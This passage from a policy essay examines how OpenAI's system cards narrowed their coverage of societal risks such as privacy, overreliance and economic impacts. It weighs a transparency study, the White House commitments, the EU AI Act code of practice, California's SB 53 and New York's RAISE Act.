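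The study directly addresses only one of the five GPT-4 card topics, privacy. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how people use a model, including trust, inequality and employment, which excludes overreliance and economic impacts. Its labour category covers people who label data and moderate content, not workers whose jobs AI might change. The study also doesn't score weapons or acceleration risk.

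The average score for all developers fell from 0.82 in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when all 22 models scored zero for privacy. In the third quarter of 2025 the average rose to 0.66, with privacy at 0.64. That quarter had only 11 models, so a change in which companies released models could explain much of the rise. The fall in environmental reporting is clearer than the overall trend, because it continued while the other scores recovered.

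Outside evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. The study's design probably explains part of that gap. A developer's report gets a zero for every subject it omits, but an outside study of bias isn't marked down for ignoring privacy. The comparison shows that outsiders who evaluate a subject usually describe their work well, but not that they cover every model.

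The interviews are the most useful for explaining the gaps. One person at a company said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies don't report on the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they don't want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of good tests and the time it takes to design them.

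Reuel and colleagues concluded that some subjects, including privacy, are hard to measure and that companies have given others a lower priority. The difficulty of measuring privacy is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI, which could repeat the extraction test that outsiders have already run on ChatGPT. The ten interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked at OpenAI. Their interviews support commercial priorities as an explanation for the industry, but only by inference for OpenAI's cards.

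### What OpenAI promised and what the law requires

In July 2023, as part of a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, OpenAI and six other companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model, "including discussion of societal risks, such as effects on fairness and bias". The reports should also include the results of safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Of the four duties considered here, only this one includes a public discussion of societal risks in general.

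Overreliance, privacy and economic impacts would all ordinarily count as societal risks, but fairness and bias are the only examples in that sentence, and a company could keep the promise by writing a few paragraphs on those two. The commitments also apply only to models more powerful than the leading models of mid-2023, which included GPT-4, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

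OpenAI treated the commitments as a reason to publish, writing in the introduction to the GPT-4o card that it was sharing the card "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House". Publishing a card with a societal impacts chapter was a reasonable way to keep them. A later card that left out societal risks entirely would be hard to reconcile with the commitments, but a section on bias alone would arguably be enough.

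More specific promises are easier to enforce, even without a law. In its first framework, OpenAI promised a public scorecard with a rating for each category of risk. In late July 2024, its web page for GPT-4o gave only an overall rating of "medium". Critics could point to exactly what was missing, which nobody can do for "societal risks", and the card published two weeks later had all the ratings.

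OpenAI also decides which releases need a card. In April 2025 it told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't have a card. When it announced its new framework that same week, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with "each frontier model release".

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets them. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would sign. Signatories that develop the most capable models must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks, the tests they ran and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. METR's (2025) outline of the code's requirements lists these reports separately from public documentation. The public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

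Developers who sign must always consider the four risks that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU, and mass unemployment would affect society. But the developer initially judges whether its own model poses such a risk, and it may record that judgement in a document that the public never sees.

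California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating the system card itself. It requires a company to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and the report can be part of a system card. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with an unconventional weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

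No amount of gradual job loss or lost skill would meet that definition. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes some of OpenAI's own promises enforceable. Unfortunately, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to California's law, is also about catastrophic harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq briefing, so it didn't apply to Astra's release.

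| Duty | What a release document must contain | Which GPT-4 topics it covers | In force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Public report on capabilities, limits, safety tests and societal risks | Potentially all, but bias alone might satisfy it | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| EU code of practice | Report to the AI Office on systemic risks, with a public summary where needed | Unconventional weapons; others if the developer finds a systemic risk | Yes: duties under the Act since August 2025, and enforcement powers since August 2026 |
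| California's SB 53 | Public report with basic facts and, for large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Unconventional weapons | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information on catastrophic risks, broadly as in California | Unconventional weapons | No, from 1 January 2027 |

OpenAI therefore broke no law on this list by leaving economic impacts, overreliance or acceleration out of its public cards. Privacy law applies to how the company handles personal data, but it doesn't require a system card to cover the subject. The listed laws may even have reinforced the narrowing, because companies can see from them which parts of a card a regulator will read.

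### Separate studies or a section in the card?

OpenAI could argue that leaving these topics out improved the cards. The 2023 sections on work and overreliance had almost no data, while OpenAI's later trial with MIT took weeks and measured effects on real users. Measuring effects on wages takes economists even longer. A team that has to write something for every launch may repeat the same cautious paragraphs, which readers will learn to skip. Reuel and colleagues warn that pointing out gaps in reporting could encourage this kind of superficial compliance.

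This argument is right if the goal is to find out what AI does to people. A good study published a year after a model's release is more useful than a bad section on launch day, and most of the effects come from AI in general, so splitting them by model would be artificial.

But a system card also records a decision. The public would not know that OpenAI launched GPT-4 despite its forecasters' views on delaying it if the company had left those views out of the card. A later study of the AI industry could measure how much faster rivals moved, but it couldn't show what OpenAI knew in March 2023 or whether it had considered waiting.

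A company can decide on a release date first and write the risk discussion afterwards, so a section in a card doesn't prove that anyone weighed the risk. OpenAI published the GPT-4o card after it had launched the text version. But a company that has to write down what it considered must at least choose between describing its reasoning and admitting that it had none.

OpenAI could do this in little space by listing the societal risks it considered before a launch, linking to its latest study of each, and saying whether any of them changed the release. It could also say which risks it hadn't looked at. Its current promise to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" could cover this if OpenAI interpreted it broadly. But it promises to publish further context only if that context was decisive, so it could leave out a concern it took seriously and then overruled.
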